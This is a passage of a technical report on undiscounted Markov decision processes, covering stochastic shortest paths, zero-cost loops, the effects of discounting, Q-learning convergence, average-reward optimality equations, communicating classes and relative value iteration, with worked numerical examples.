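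Policy iteration finds it. Let μ be a proper policy and let μ′ be greedy for J_μ. Then T_μ′J_μ = TJ_μ ≤ T_μJ_μ = J_μ, so μ′ is proper by the lemma, and by monotonicity its cost from every state is at most that of μ. If there are finitely many policies, the costs stop falling after finitely many rounds, and then J_μ = TJ_μ.

Value iteration converges to the solution of the Bellman equation from any starting table. Call this solution J*, and let μ be the proper policy whose costs it contains. The low starting table is J* with some δ > 0 subtracted from every entry except the terminal one. Applying T to this table gives entries at most δ below those of TJ* = J*, so the first sweep lowers no entry, and by monotonicity neither does any later sweep. The tables rise to a limit no higher than J*. This limit solves the Bellman equation, so it is J*. The high starting table contains the costs of μ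 when every step costs an extra δ. Sweeps from this table never raise an entry, and the limit is again J*. If δ is large enough, any starting table lies between the low and high tables. Monotonicity keeps it between them after every sweep, so it also converges to J*.

J* is also the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, including one that changes its rule over time. The cost of such a policy over k steps is at least the value that k sweeps produce from a table of zeros, and those values converge to J* as k grows.

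With infinitely many actions, a minimum may not exist. Bertsekas and Yu recall the blackmailer's problem as an example in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (2013). In each period, a blackmailer demands a positive sum u of at most 1, and the arrangement ends with probability u². Always demanding u earns 1/u on average before the end. Every such policy is proper, but a smaller demand always earns more, so none of them is best.

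### Loops that cost nothing

The assumption that improper policies cost infinitely much fails when an agent can go round in circles for free. Bertsekas and Yu show the consequences with a single state where the agent can stay at a cost of a or leave at a cost of b:

T(J) = min{a + J, b}.

Let a = 0 and b = 5. The optimal cost is 0, since the agent can stay forever at no cost. But every number up to 5 solves J = min{J, 5}. Value iteration stops immediately if it starts at or below 5, and goes to 5 if it starts above, so it finds the optimal cost only if it starts at 0. Policy iteration can also fail if it starts with the policy of leaving. Leaving costs 5, and staying for one step and then leaving also costs 5, so if the algorithm keeps its current action in a tie, it never switches to staying.

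When staying costs 1, an entry that is too low rises by 1 in every sweep until it is right, but when staying costs 0, it remains too low.

Zero-cost loops are common in practice. A maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere has them, because the agent can wander without penalty. In the one-state version, the cost of staying is a = 0 and the cost of leaving is b = −1. The agent should leave, and the optimal cost is −1, but every number less than or equal to −1 solves the Bellman equation. Value iteration reaches −1 in one sweep if it starts from 0, but if it starts from −10 it stays there. Policy iteration can alternate between the two actions, because leaving is better under the values of the staying policy, while the actions tie under the values of the leaving policy. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis exclude stopping problems in which the agent incurs no cost until it chooses to stop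 for this reason.

With random transitions and costs of both signs, the optimal costs may not solve the Bellman equation. In another example from Bertsekas and Yu, a fair coin toss sends the process into one of two loops. The running total of costs alternates between 1 and −1 in one loop and between −1 and 1 in the other. Because these totals never settle, Bertsekas and Yu define the cost as the upper limit of the expected running total, which is 1 for each loop. From the start, the two loops cancel on average, so the expected total is 0 at every date and the cost is 0. The Bellman equation would require that cost to be 1, the average of the two loops' costs.

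### A small charge for every step

Bertsekas and Yu fix the problem caused by the zero-cost loop by adding a small amount δ to the cost of every step. In the one-state example with b = 5, the operator becomes min{J, 5} + δ. Its only fixed point is 5 + δ, which approaches 5 as δ goes to zero.

This works in general if there is a proper policy and the optimal costs are finite. An improper policy incurs the charge infinitely often from some state, so its cost there becomes infinite. A proper policy incurs it only a finite number of times on average, so its cost barely changes when δ is small. The altered problem therefore satisfies the assumptions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, and as δ goes to zero its optimal costs approach the lowest costs that proper policies can achieve. Bertsekas and Yu also give a version of policy iteration that reduces δ as it iterates and converges to the same costs.

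The charge must be small enough not to change the ranking of proper policies. If one route costs 10 and takes 100 steps, and another costs 10.5 and takes 2, the first route remains better only if δ is below about 0.0051. But a small charge makes value iteration slow. With δ = 0.01 and b = 5, it needs 501 sweeps to get from 0 to 5.01.

Starting value iteration from high cost estimates avoids the slow climb. Bertsekas and Yu prove that, even without the charge, it converges to the best cost among proper policies from any table that is at least that cost in every state. If each state has finitely many actions, convergence is geometric, because the errors of estimates that start this high shrink at least as fast as they do under the best proper policy.

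The repair finds a cost of 5, whereas the optimal cost in the original problem was 0. For a driver who has to arrive, 5 is the right answer because staying at home for free is no solution, while 0 is right for an owner who only wants to spend as little as possible. For the owner's case, when all costs are nonnegative, Bertsekas and Yu transform the problem into one that satisfies the stronger assumptions. Guillot and Stauffer put the requirement to arrive into the definition of the problem. They then need only a path to the target from every state and no cycles with negative expected cost, which can be checked by linear programming. Under these conditions they prove that the best policy that arrives can be deterministic and the same at every step.

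Outside shortest-path problems, too, the algorithms can find a cost other than the optimal one. Bertsekas (2017), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, considers a number x that grows by a fixed factor in each step, to which a controller can add a correction u at a cost of u². Suppose the factor is 2. Nothing penalizes a large x, so the optimal policy is to do nothing and let x grow, at a cost of 0. But value iteration from the table Px² replaces P with 4P/(P + 1), so P tends to 3 from any positive start. The cost 3x² belongs to the best linear rule that brings x back to zero, u = −1.5x, which halves x in each step. Bertsekas calls a policy regular if repeatedly applying its own operator converges to its true costs from every table in a chosen set. He models this definition on proper policies, and in his theory the standard algorithms, started high enough, find the best regular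 policy instead of the best policy overall.

### How a discount can keep an agent from its goal

A discount factor also gives the Bellman equation a unique solution, but it can be the solution of a different task. Suppose again that staying costs 1 a step, and that leaving costs 150. Without a discount the agent should leave at once, because staying for ever costs infinitely much. With a discount factor the operator is

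T(x) = min{1 + γx, 150},

and staying for ever costs 1/(1 − γ), which is only 100 for γ = 0.99. Value iteration converges to 100 at the guaranteed rate, and the greedy policy stays for ever. At γ = 0.99 the agent never takes an exit that costs more than 100. It takes the exit at 150 only if γ is above 1 − 1/150, or about 0.9933.

Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to assuming a 1% chance at each step that the process ends at no further cost. Under that assumption, waiting costs 100 on average, which is less than the alternative's cost of 150, so the agent waits. If the real task has no such random ending, it waits forever.

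A long path to the exit can have the same effect as a high exit cost. Suppose the path has N steps that cost 2 each, while staying at the start costs 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the path has a discounted cost of 200(1 − 0.99ᴺ), which exceeds the discounted cost of staying forever, 100, once N reaches 69. The agent takes a path of 68 steps but never starts one of 69, although the undiscounted cost of the longer path is only 138. No error appears in the computation, because the table converges and the policy is optimal for the discounted problem.

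Discounting does help in the maze with a reward only at the exit. The operator becomes min{γJ, −1}, whose only fixed point is −1, and the agent leaves at once. For a free loop with an exit that costs 5, the operator is min{γJ, 5}, whose only fixed point is 0, so the agent stays. Charging δ for every step instead would make it leave. The two methods can select opposite policies because the total cost of waiting is bounded under discounting but grows without limit under a per-step charge.

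### Q-learning without a discount

These results extend to Q-learning, though one gap took eighteen years to close. If every policy is proper, the operator for Q-learning's table contracts in a weighted sup norm, where each state-action pair has the weight of its state. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence for this case in 1992. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a new proof that allows unbounded random costs with finite variance and lets the choice of which entry to update next depend on the agent's past experience. Every entry must still receive infinitely many updates, and the terminal state's entries must start at 0.

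Under the weaker assumptions, where some policies are improper but have infinite cost, the operator F for Q-learning's table is only monotone and nonexpansive. Tsitsiklis encloses the table in a sequence of shrinking boxes around the correct table Q*. The highest table U in the first box is Q* plus a constant large enough that U lies above every table the algorithm produces. The highest table in the next box is the average of U and FU, which is nowhere above U. The lowest table moves up in the same way, and both converge to Q*. Because the sampling errors average out, the learned table eventually enters each box and stays there.

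The first box exists only if the entries stay bounded. Discounting guarantees this. Without it, the entries have no bound fixed in advance, and the sampling errors can grow with them. Tsitsiklis proved boundedness when the costs and starting entries are nonnegative. This covers a driver learning the shortest route on a map with random travel times, provided that every circuit takes a positive time on average. For costs of both signs, he suggested cutting the entries back whenever they grow too large, which requires some advance knowledge of the answer. He left open whether the entries stay bounded without this step.

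Yu and Bertsekas (2012) proved in *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the iterates stay bounded with probability one. Q-learning therefore converges under the same two assumptions on policies that value iteration needs.

Convergence can be very slow. In the earlier choice between staying at a cost of 1 and leaving at a cost of 2, suppose the entry for leaving is correct and the entry for staying starts at −10. While the entry for staying is below 2, each new estimate is 1 higher than the current entry, so an update with step size α raises it by α. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which satisfy the usual conditions, the entry takes 91,380 updates to reach 2, and the greedy action is to stay until it does. Value iteration took twelve sweeps.

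In a companion paper, *Q-learning and policy iteration algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems* (2012), Yu and Bertsekas noted that discounted problems and stochastic shortest paths were the only decision processes for which anyone had proved that classical Q-learning converges when updates come in arbitrary order and may use outdated entries.

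## Average reward and the connectivity of the decision process

The shortest-path results do not apply to the problem of an owner who repairs a machine whenever it wears out, because that process never ends. The average reward per week satisfies its own Bellman equation. Whether that equation has a solution, and whether that solution is unique, depends on which states the agent can reach from which others.

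### Gain and bias

The gain of a policy, its long-run average reward per step, may depend on the starting state s:

g(s) = lim (1/n) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁], starting from s, as n grows.

With finitely many states, this limit exists for every policy that keeps to one rule, but it may not exist for a policy whose rule changes over time. For example, if an owner works for one week, idles for two, works for four, idles for eight and so on, the average never settles. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define the gain as the lower limit of the average, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Some deterministic policy that keeps to one rule does at least as well as any other policy, even if the other policy is judged by the upper limit of its average.

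The owner who runs a good machine and repairs a worn one has a gain of 5/6 from either state. Someone who starts with a worn machine is nevertheless worse off, because the first week goes on the repair. The bias measures such differences. It is the expected total of a policy's rewards in excess of its gain:

h(s) = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …], starting from s.

Starting with a good machine, the expected weekly rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.84, 0.832 and so on, and their differences from 5/6 add up to 0.139. Starting with a worn machine, the rewards are 0, 1, 0.8, 0.84 and so on, and the differences add up to −0.694. A good machine is therefore worth 0.139 − (−0.694) = 5/6 more to this owner than a worn one.

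If a policy runs in a fixed cycle, the running total of the excesses may never settle. For example, rewards that alternate between 1 and 0 have a gain of 1/2, and if the 1 comes first, the totals go 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, and so on. The bias is then the long-run average of the totals, which is 1/4 for an agent that starts with the 1 and −1/4 for an agent that starts with the 0.

### The average-reward optimality equation

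Let Vₙ(s) be the largest expected total reward that an agent can collect in n steps from state s. Undiscounted value iteration from a table of zeros computes these totals, so Vₙ₊₁ = TVₙ. Suppose that over a long run every further step adds the same amount g, and that the starting state contributes a fixed amount h(s). Then Vₙ(s) is close to ng + h(s). Substituting this on both sides gives

(n + 1)g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) (ng + h(s′)) ].

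The probabilities sum to one, so ng comes out of the maximum and cancels against the left-hand side. What remains is the average-reward optimality equation:

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

The gain plus the bias of a state equals the maximum, over actions, of the one-step reward plus the expected bias of the next state. For the machine, g = 5/6, h(good) = 5/6 and h(worn) = 0 satisfy this equation. In the worn state, running gives 0.5 and repairing gives 5/6, so the maximum is 5/6, which equals g + h(worn). In the good state, running gives 1 + 0.8 × 5/6 = 5/3 and repairing gives 5/6, so the maximum is 5/3, which equals g + h(good).

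That derivation assumed that the totals settle into a regular pattern. A short argument shows that a solution is useful whether or not they do. If g and h solve the equation, every action in every state satisfies

r(s, a) ≤ g + h(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′).

Summing this inequality over n steps of any policy cancels the intermediate biases, so the expected total reward is at most ng plus the bias of the starting state minus the expected bias of the final one. These two biases differ by at most the span of h, so their difference divided by n goes to zero as n grows. No policy therefore has a gain above g from any state. For a policy that is greedy with respect to h, every inequality is an equality, so its gain is g from every state.

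The equation therefore has no solution if the best gain depends on the starting state.

As with the undiscounted Bellman equation, adding a constant to every h(s) gives another solution, so the equation determines only the differences in h between states. For the machine, the two biases must differ by 5/6, but they could be 0.139 and −0.694, 5/6 and 0, or 100 + 5/6 and 100. Defining bias as a sum picks out the solution whose average over a long run of the policy is zero, but theorists often call any solution h a bias.

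### The classes of decision process

Under a fixed policy, the process eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and whose states it keeps revisiting. States outside every recurrent class are transient, meaning the process visits them only finitely often. Decision processes are classified by what these sets look like under different policies. The machine's decision process moves through most of these categories as its owner gets more actions to choose from.

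Suppose at first that the owner has to repair a worn machine and can run a good one at either full or half speed. A good machine wears out with probability 0.2 a week at full speed and 0.1 at half speed. Every policy keeps visiting both states, so the process is recurrent.

Suppose the owner can also repair a good machine instead of running it. Always doing so keeps the machine good forever, so the worn state is transient under that policy. Every policy still has exactly one recurrent class, so the process is unichain.

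If the owner may also run a worn machine, the process is the one from the start of the report. The policy that repairs a good machine and runs a worn one never changes the machine's state, so it has two recurrent classes of one state each. Its gain is 0 from the good state and 0.5 from the worn state. The process is therefore no longer unichain, but it is communicating, because each state can be reached from the other under some policy.

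Finally, suppose the machine arrives in a crate that takes a week to unpack, whatever the owner does. No policy returns the machine to the crate, so the process is weakly communicating rather than communicating. This means that every policy eventually leaves certain states for good, and each of the remaining states is reachable from every other.

If the owner can scrap the machine, and a scrapped machine earns nothing forever, the process is not even weakly communicating, because the owner can avoid the scrapped state but cannot leave it.

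Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, distinguish recurrent processes, in which every policy connects all the states, from communicating ones, in which, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Recurrent processes are both unichain and communicating, and both of those classes lie inside the weakly communicating one. Neither the unichain nor the communicating class contains the other. For example, a machine that its owner can only run, and that stays worn once it is worn, is unichain but not communicating.

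A process is multichain if it is not unichain, so the machine with all its options is both communicating and multichain. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that some authors use "multichain" more loosely, for any decision process.

| Class | Same best gain from every start? | One solution up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Yes | Yes |
| Unichain | Yes | Yes |
| Communicating | Yes | Not always |
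| Weakly communicating | Yes | Not always |
| Not weakly communicating | Only by coincidence of the rewards | Not always, and often no solution |

In a unichain process, each policy has the same gain from every starting state, because it always ends up in the same recurrent class. In a communicating process, a policy's gain can depend on the starting state, but the optimal gain is the same from every state. This is because the agent can always reach the best recurrent class, and the finitely many steps it spends in transient states do not affect the average. *An improved algorithm for solving communicating average reward Markov decision processes* (1991) uses this result in an algorithm that searches only among policies with one recurrent class, since one of those is always optimal.

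### Why unichain processes have one solution

Suppose that two tables h and k both solve the equation, and let d = k − h. A policy that is greedy for h satisfies the equation for h exactly, while for k its actions give at most the maximum. Subtracting shows that d in any state is at least its expected value one step later under this policy. In the policy's recurrent class, the set of states that the process keeps revisiting, d cannot keep falling, so it is constant, and this constant is its smallest value over all states. By the same argument with h and k exchanged, d takes its largest value throughout the recurrent class of a policy that is greedy for k.

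In a unichain process these two recurrent classes share a state. Otherwise, an agent could follow each policy inside its own class, and this combined policy would have two recurrent classes, which a unichain process does not allow. At the shared state, d equals both its minimum and its maximum, so d is the same in every state, and h and k differ by a constant.

A deterministic process is unichain exactly when any two of its cycles share a state, a criterion that Arora and colleagues take from Feinberg and Yang. For example, suppose a courier must drive to another one of three towns every day. Every cycle passes through at least two of the towns, so any two cycles share one. If the courier may also stay in one particular town, staying there is a cycle that shares no town with the cycle between the other two, so the process is no longer unichain. Joining two unichain processes by one action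 in each direction also usually produces a process that is not unichain. Arora and colleagues therefore call the condition too stringent.

Some proofs need an even stronger assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε^{-2} Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, assume there is one state that the agent can reach from every other state under every policy. The courier who may not stay overnight violates this assumption, because for each town there is a policy that shuttles between the other two.

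The uniqueness argument uses the unichain condition only to ensure that two greedy policies overlap. Every greedy policy for a solution is optimal, and the machine with all its options has only one optimal policy. Its solution is therefore unique up to a constant, even though the process is not unichain.

### Two towns and a range of biases

A trader earns 1 for each day spent working in either of two towns and 0 for a day spent moving to the other. The process is communicating, since the trader can always move. It is not unichain, because always staying gives two recurrent classes. The best gain is 1, and the optimality equation for the two towns is

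1 + h(1) = max{1 + h(1), h(2)}

1 + h(2) = max{1 + h(2), h(1)}.

The first line holds whenever h(2) is at most h(1) + 1, and the second whenever h(1) is at most h(2) + 1. So every pair of biases that differ by at most 1 is a solution. For example, (0, 0) and (0, 0.7) are both solutions, but adding the same constant to both biases in one pair cannot produce the other.

Most of these solutions are not the bias of any policy, if bias means the sum of excess rewards. A trader who always stays has an excess of zero every day, so the two biases are equal. A trader who leaves town 1 for good gives up one day's reward, so the biases differ by 1. No policy with a gain of 1 produces a difference of 0.7. The greedy policies are still optimal. With biases (0, 0.7), the trader stays in both towns. With (0, 1), staying and moving tie in town 1, but moving once does not lower the average reward.

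The two biases can differ by at most the reward that a move forgoes. If a moving day also paid 1, they would have to be equal, and if it paid −2, they could differ by up to 3. The optimality equation doesn't determine the difference within this range, because an optimal trader never has to go back and forth between the two states.

Wan and colleagues deduce from a 1978 theory by Schweitzer and Federgruen exactly when the solutions for a weakly communicating process differ by more than a constant. Two separate sets of states must both be recurrent classes under some optimal policy, and travelling between them repeatedly must lower the average reward. They call this situation common in practice, though it requires an exact tie in gain. If town 2 paid 0.9 a day, the trader there should move, h(1) would have to equal h(2) + 1, and the solution would again be unique up to a constant. Ties are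 plausible where a process contains copies of the same thing, such as identical machines or towns. A method for all weakly communicating processes must handle ties, which complicates the algorithms that solve the equation.

### Two absorbing states and a second equation

A decision process can have two states with no way out of either, one giving a reward of 1 at every step and the other a reward of 0. The optimality equation for the first is g + h = 1 + h, so g = 1, and for the second it is g + h = 0 + h, so g = 0. No single number satisfies both, so the gain has to be a table g(s) with one entry for each state.

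The equation for the biases is then no longer enough to choose the best action. Suppose we add a fork where one road leads to the state with reward 1 and gives no reward on the way, while the other leads to the state with reward 0 and gives a reward of 5 on the way. The agent should give up the 5, because the first road earns more in the long run. But each absorbing state's equation holds for any bias, so we can set both biases to 0. The road to the state with reward 0 then scores 5 and the other scores 0, so a greedy agent takes the 5 and earns nothing afterwards.

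The remedy is to compare gains before biases, with a separate equation for the gain:

g(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ], over only those actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation.

At the fork, the gain equation gives max{1, 0} = 1, which leaves only the action leading to the better state. The bias equation then gives h(fork) = h(better state) − 1, because that step earns no reward while the gain is 1. Howard's policy iteration for multichain problems solves these nested equations. In a weakly communicating process, the best gain is the same in every state, so the gain equation rules out no action and can be dropped.

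### Traps and a single stream of experience

An agent that knows the process can use the two equations to avoid the worthless state, but an agent that has to learn the process cannot always avoid it. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs*, describe weakly communicating processes as the most general class in which an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a policy with the best gain from a single stream of experience, without the agent ever being reset. They credit the point to Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, which first appeared in 2009.

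Bartlett and Tewari study regret, the best gain times the number of steps minus the reward the agent actually collects. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's average reward approaches the best gain. They write that no algorithm can guarantee this in general, because the agent may be in a state from which it can't reach the best states. On its own, this could be just an objection to comparing the agent with the best gain, since an agent that starts in the worthless state does as well as possible from there. The fork gives a stronger reason.

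Suppose the agent does not know which of two identical-looking roads leads to the state with reward 1. Any algorithm takes the left road with some probability q. The agent then ends up in the worthless state with probability 1 − q if the left road is the good one, and with probability q if the right road is. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in one of the two cases the agent loses, on average, at least half of the reward it could have had. Learning for longer does not help, because the agent can find out which road is right only by taking one, and then it cannot come back.

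In a weakly communicating process a mistake costs no more than the way back. If rewards are never negative, each step of a journey from s to s′ gives up at most g, so the optimality equation implies that

h(s′) − h(s) ≤ g × (expected number of steps from s to s′).

The machine and the two towns both reach this bound. For the machine, repairing takes one week and the biases differ by 5/6. For the towns, moving takes one day and the biases may differ by 1. Bartlett and Tewari prove that the regret of their algorithm, REGAL, is proportional to the span of h and to the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody can run REGAL in that form, because its tuning depends on how often the agent will visit each state. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports a mistake in the regret bound for a variant meant to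 avoid this problem. The argument about traps does not depend on either result.

Weak communication is the most general condition only among those that concern the transitions alone. Suppose that an agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or leave it for an absorbing state that gives 1. This process is not weakly communicating, because the agent can stay in the first state forever. But the absorbing state is the better one, and an agent that keeps trying both actions will eventually reach it. Wan and colleagues note that their convergence result for Q-learning extends to such cases, provided that the best gain is the same from every state and that choosing all actions at random leads to a single recurrent class. In general, though, an agent that does not yet know the rewards cannot count on an absorbing state being a good one.

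Even in a weakly communicating process, the agent visits the transient states only finitely often, so, as Wan and Sutton remark, no algorithm can guarantee correct values for them. This does not affect the gain. Resetting the agent to the fork from either absorbing state removes the difficulty altogether, because the agent can then try both roads as often as it likes.

### How hard the conditions are to check

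A process is communicating exactly when a policy that chooses every action with positive probability in every state produces a chain with one recurrent class and no transient states. It is weakly communicating exactly when this chain has one recurrent class and any transient states are transient under every policy. Standard graph algorithms can check both conditions in time polynomial in the size of the process.

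The unichain condition is much harder to check, because it concerns every policy and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Tsitsiklis (2007) proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether some policy has more than one recurrent class is NP-complete. One can quickly verify that a given policy has more than one recurrent class, but no known algorithm always finds such a policy in polynomial time when one exists. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every other NP-complete problem.

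His proof translates a known NP-complete problem into a decision process. The problem asks whether one can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The process has two hubs, a and b, and a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. From any variable's state, the agent can go to either hub. At a, a random variable or clause comes up, and at b, only a variable does. When a variable comes up, the agent moves to its "true" or "false" state, and its choice may depend on the hub. When a clause comes up, the agent picks one of its three parts and moves to the state that makes that part hold.

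A policy has two recurrent classes only if a and b never lead to each other. The state that the agent chooses for a variable after a must then lead back to a, and the state it chooses after b must lead back to b, so the two choices differ. The choices after a assign a truth value to each variable. The agent can return to a from every clause only if this assignment makes some part of each clause true. Two recurrent classes are therefore possible exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true.

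Testing whether a process is unichain is fast if the process is deterministic. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) also gives fast algorithms for processes with a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, or a state that some action makes absorbing.

Tsitsiklis concludes that weak communication, which he calls weak accessibility, is the natural condition for a constant best gain. It is more general than the unichain condition and easy to check. He also proves that no weaker condition on the transitions alone guarantees a constant best gain, apart from numerical accidents. If a process is not weakly communicating, it has two states i and j, each recurrent under some policy, such that the agent cannot get from i to j. If the reward is higher in j than in every other state, the best gain is higher from j than from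 i, and small changes to the rewards do not remove the difference.

The unichain condition still matters when the agent has to respect constraints on its long-run behaviour. Under that condition, an optimal policy can use one fixed rule, possibly a random one. Without it, the best policy may need to change its rule over time. Suppose the trader must spend half of all days in each town. With a fixed rule, the trader has to keep moving at a steady rate, which keeps the average reward below 1. A lower rate always gives a higher average, so no fixed rule is optimal. A trader who stays for one day, then two, then three and so on divides the time equally in the long run, moves more and more rarely, and earns an average of 1.

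## Computing average-reward policies without a discount

When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration and policy iteration can still find the best long-run average reward, called the optimal gain. Without a discount, the values in value iteration grow forever, but their growth rate gives the optimal gain.

### Growth by the gain at every sweep

For the machine, undiscounted value iteration from zeros gives the following tables:

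| Sweep | Good | Worn | Change for good | Change for worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.556 | 2.72 | 0.836 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4.3888 | 3.556 | 0.8328 | 0.836 |
| 6 | 5.2222 | 4.3888 | 0.8334 | 0.8328 |

Both changes approach the best gain, 5/6, which lies between the smallest and largest change at every sweep. Let m and M be the smallest and largest changes when a sweep updates a table V. One step of any policy, followed by a final reward given by V, is worth at most V + M. Repeating this for n steps shows that no policy collects more than nM plus a bounded amount, so no gain exceeds M. By the same argument, the policy greedy for V has a gain of at least m. It therefore falls short of the best gain by at most M − m, the span of the change. After six sweeps the span is 0.0006, so the owner can stop.

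Dividing the table by the number of sweeps also converges to the gain, but much more slowly. After six sweeps the estimate is 0.870 for a good machine and 0.731 for a worn one. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, restate the classical bound for this estimate. After k sweeps its error is at most 2/k times the sup-norm distance between the starting table and a solution h of the optimality equation. The bound holds for every finite process, but an accurate estimate of the gain does not guarantee a good policy.

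### A chain that swaps states for ever

Suppose a process alternates between two states, A and B. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the gain is 1/2. Value iteration starting from zeros gives the values (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The changes alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the bounds on the gain stay at 0 and 1.

Suppose there is a third state, C, where the agent can stay for a reward of 0.1 or move to A for a reward of 0. The agent should move, because it then averages 1/2 a step instead of 0.1. After every even number of sweeps, however, all three entries in the table are equal, so staying scores 0.1 more than moving. The greedy policy for that table therefore stays in C forever and earns 0.1 a step. The table is correct for a fixed number of steps. When an odd number remain, the agent gains 0.1 by staying for one step and loses nothing, because it moves at the next.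 The greedy policy fails because it repeats that first action at every step.

The cause is periodicity, meaning that the process can return to a state only after a multiple of some number of steps greater than one. Howard conjectured that the table minus n times the gain generally settles to a limit, but the swapping chain is a counterexample. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977) found the exact condition in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*. The limit exists from every starting table if and only if some best-gain policy, possibly a random one, is aperiodic and makes recurrent every state that is recurrent under at least one best-gain policy.

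The phrase "possibly a random one" matters because a random policy can be aperiodic when the deterministic ones are periodic. Suppose an agent in a central state can choose between a round trip of two steps and one of three steps, with the same average reward. Always choosing the same trip gives a periodic policy. Choosing at random lets the agent return after either two or three steps, so the policy is aperiodic and value iteration converges. When the condition fails, the tables still settle into a fixed cycle. Schweitzer and Federgruen prove that sampling them every J sweeps gives a limit from every start exactly when J is a multiple of a number that depends on the process. For the swapping chain that number is 2, and over two sweeps both entries grow by exactly 1.

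### Staying put with probability one half

The usual fix is the lazy transformation, in which the process stays where it is with some fixed probability at each step, whatever the action, and otherwise moves as before. It collects the usual reward either way. If the probability of staying is 1/2, the swapping chain goes to A or B with equal probability from either state. Value iteration then gives (1, 0), (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1), and from the second sweep on, both values increase by 1/2 per sweep. In the waiting room, the greedy policy moves to A from the first sweep on.

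The gain stays the same because the transformation only slows the process down. Under any policy, each visit to a state lasts longer by the same factor on average, so the share of time in each state does not change. Chen and colleagues also prove that the optimality equation of the lazy process gives the same actions. The lazy process's biases equal the original biases divided by the probability of moving, so here they double.

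Any positive probability of staying would work. With a probability of 0.1, the swapping chain's changes still alternate, but each sweep multiplies their spread by 0.8. If a process is already aperiodic, adding a chance of staying put can slow value iteration down. Once the optimal actions are greedy, each sweep multiplies the width of the machine's bracket by 0.2, compared with 0.4 when there is a one-half chance of staying put.

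A programmer can get the same effect without changing the process by averaging each new table with the old one, V ← ½V + ½TV, which Lee and Ryu call relaxed value iteration. If the starting table is half the one used for the lazy process, every later table is also half the one that value iteration gives on the lazy process.

### Relative value iteration

The entries still grow without limit, and after a million sweeps the machine's two values would both be near 833,333. D. J. White's relative value iteration (1963) removes the growth:

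1. Choose a reference state z and start from any table h.
2. Compute Th, using the undiscounted Bellman operator.
3. Subtract the number (Th)(z) from every entry, and call the result h.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the span of Th − h is small, then return the policy that is greedy for h.

With the worn state as reference, the entry for a good machine takes the values 0.5, 0.9, 0.82, 0.836, 0.8328, approaching 5/6. The entry for a worn machine is always 0. The subtracted numbers are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.82, 0.836, approaching the gain.

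The subtraction does not change the greedy actions, because lowering every entry of h by c lowers every action's score by c. The next table is also lower by c everywhere. By induction, the table after k rounds is the ordinary table after k sweeps with that table's reference entry subtracted from every entry, so the greedy policies are the same at every round.

For the same reason, relative value iteration can still fail to converge when the chain is periodic. On the swapping chain, with B as the reference state, the table alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 0). Lee and Ryu cite a classical convergence result for unichain processes that assumes every deterministic policy with the best gain is aperiodic. They also prove that the relaxed version, which averages the old and new tables, converges to a solution in every weakly communicating process.

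Subtracting the same number from every entry of the value vector stops the growth only if all entries grow at the same rate. For example, if two absorbing states give rewards of 1 and 0 per step, the difference between their values grows by 1 with every sweep, whatever number is subtracted.

### Which contraction survives

The undiscounted Bellman operator is not a contraction in any norm, but it may be one in the span seminorm, which ignores constants added to every state's value. Whether it contracts there depends on how much the next-state probabilities of different actions overlap.

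Let D = V − W be the difference between two tables. In a state s, let a be the greedy action for V. Then (TV − TW)(s) is at most the average of D over the states that follow a. In another state s′, let a′ be the greedy action for W. There the difference is at least the average of D over the states that follow a′. The span of TV − TW is therefore at most the gap between two averages of D. Probability that both averages put on the same next state cancels. If any two state-action pairs share at least a fraction ω of their next-state probability, what remains is

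span(TV − TW) ≤ (1 − ω) span(V − W).

Suppose the owner has to repair a worn machine. A good machine that runs stays good with probability 0.8, and every other action leads to a good machine for certain, so ω = 0.8 and the span contracts by a factor of 0.2. Minorization is a stronger, classical form of the condition, which requires the next-state distribution of every state-action pair to include at least a fixed positive fraction of one common distribution. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) bases its average-reward theory on minorization.

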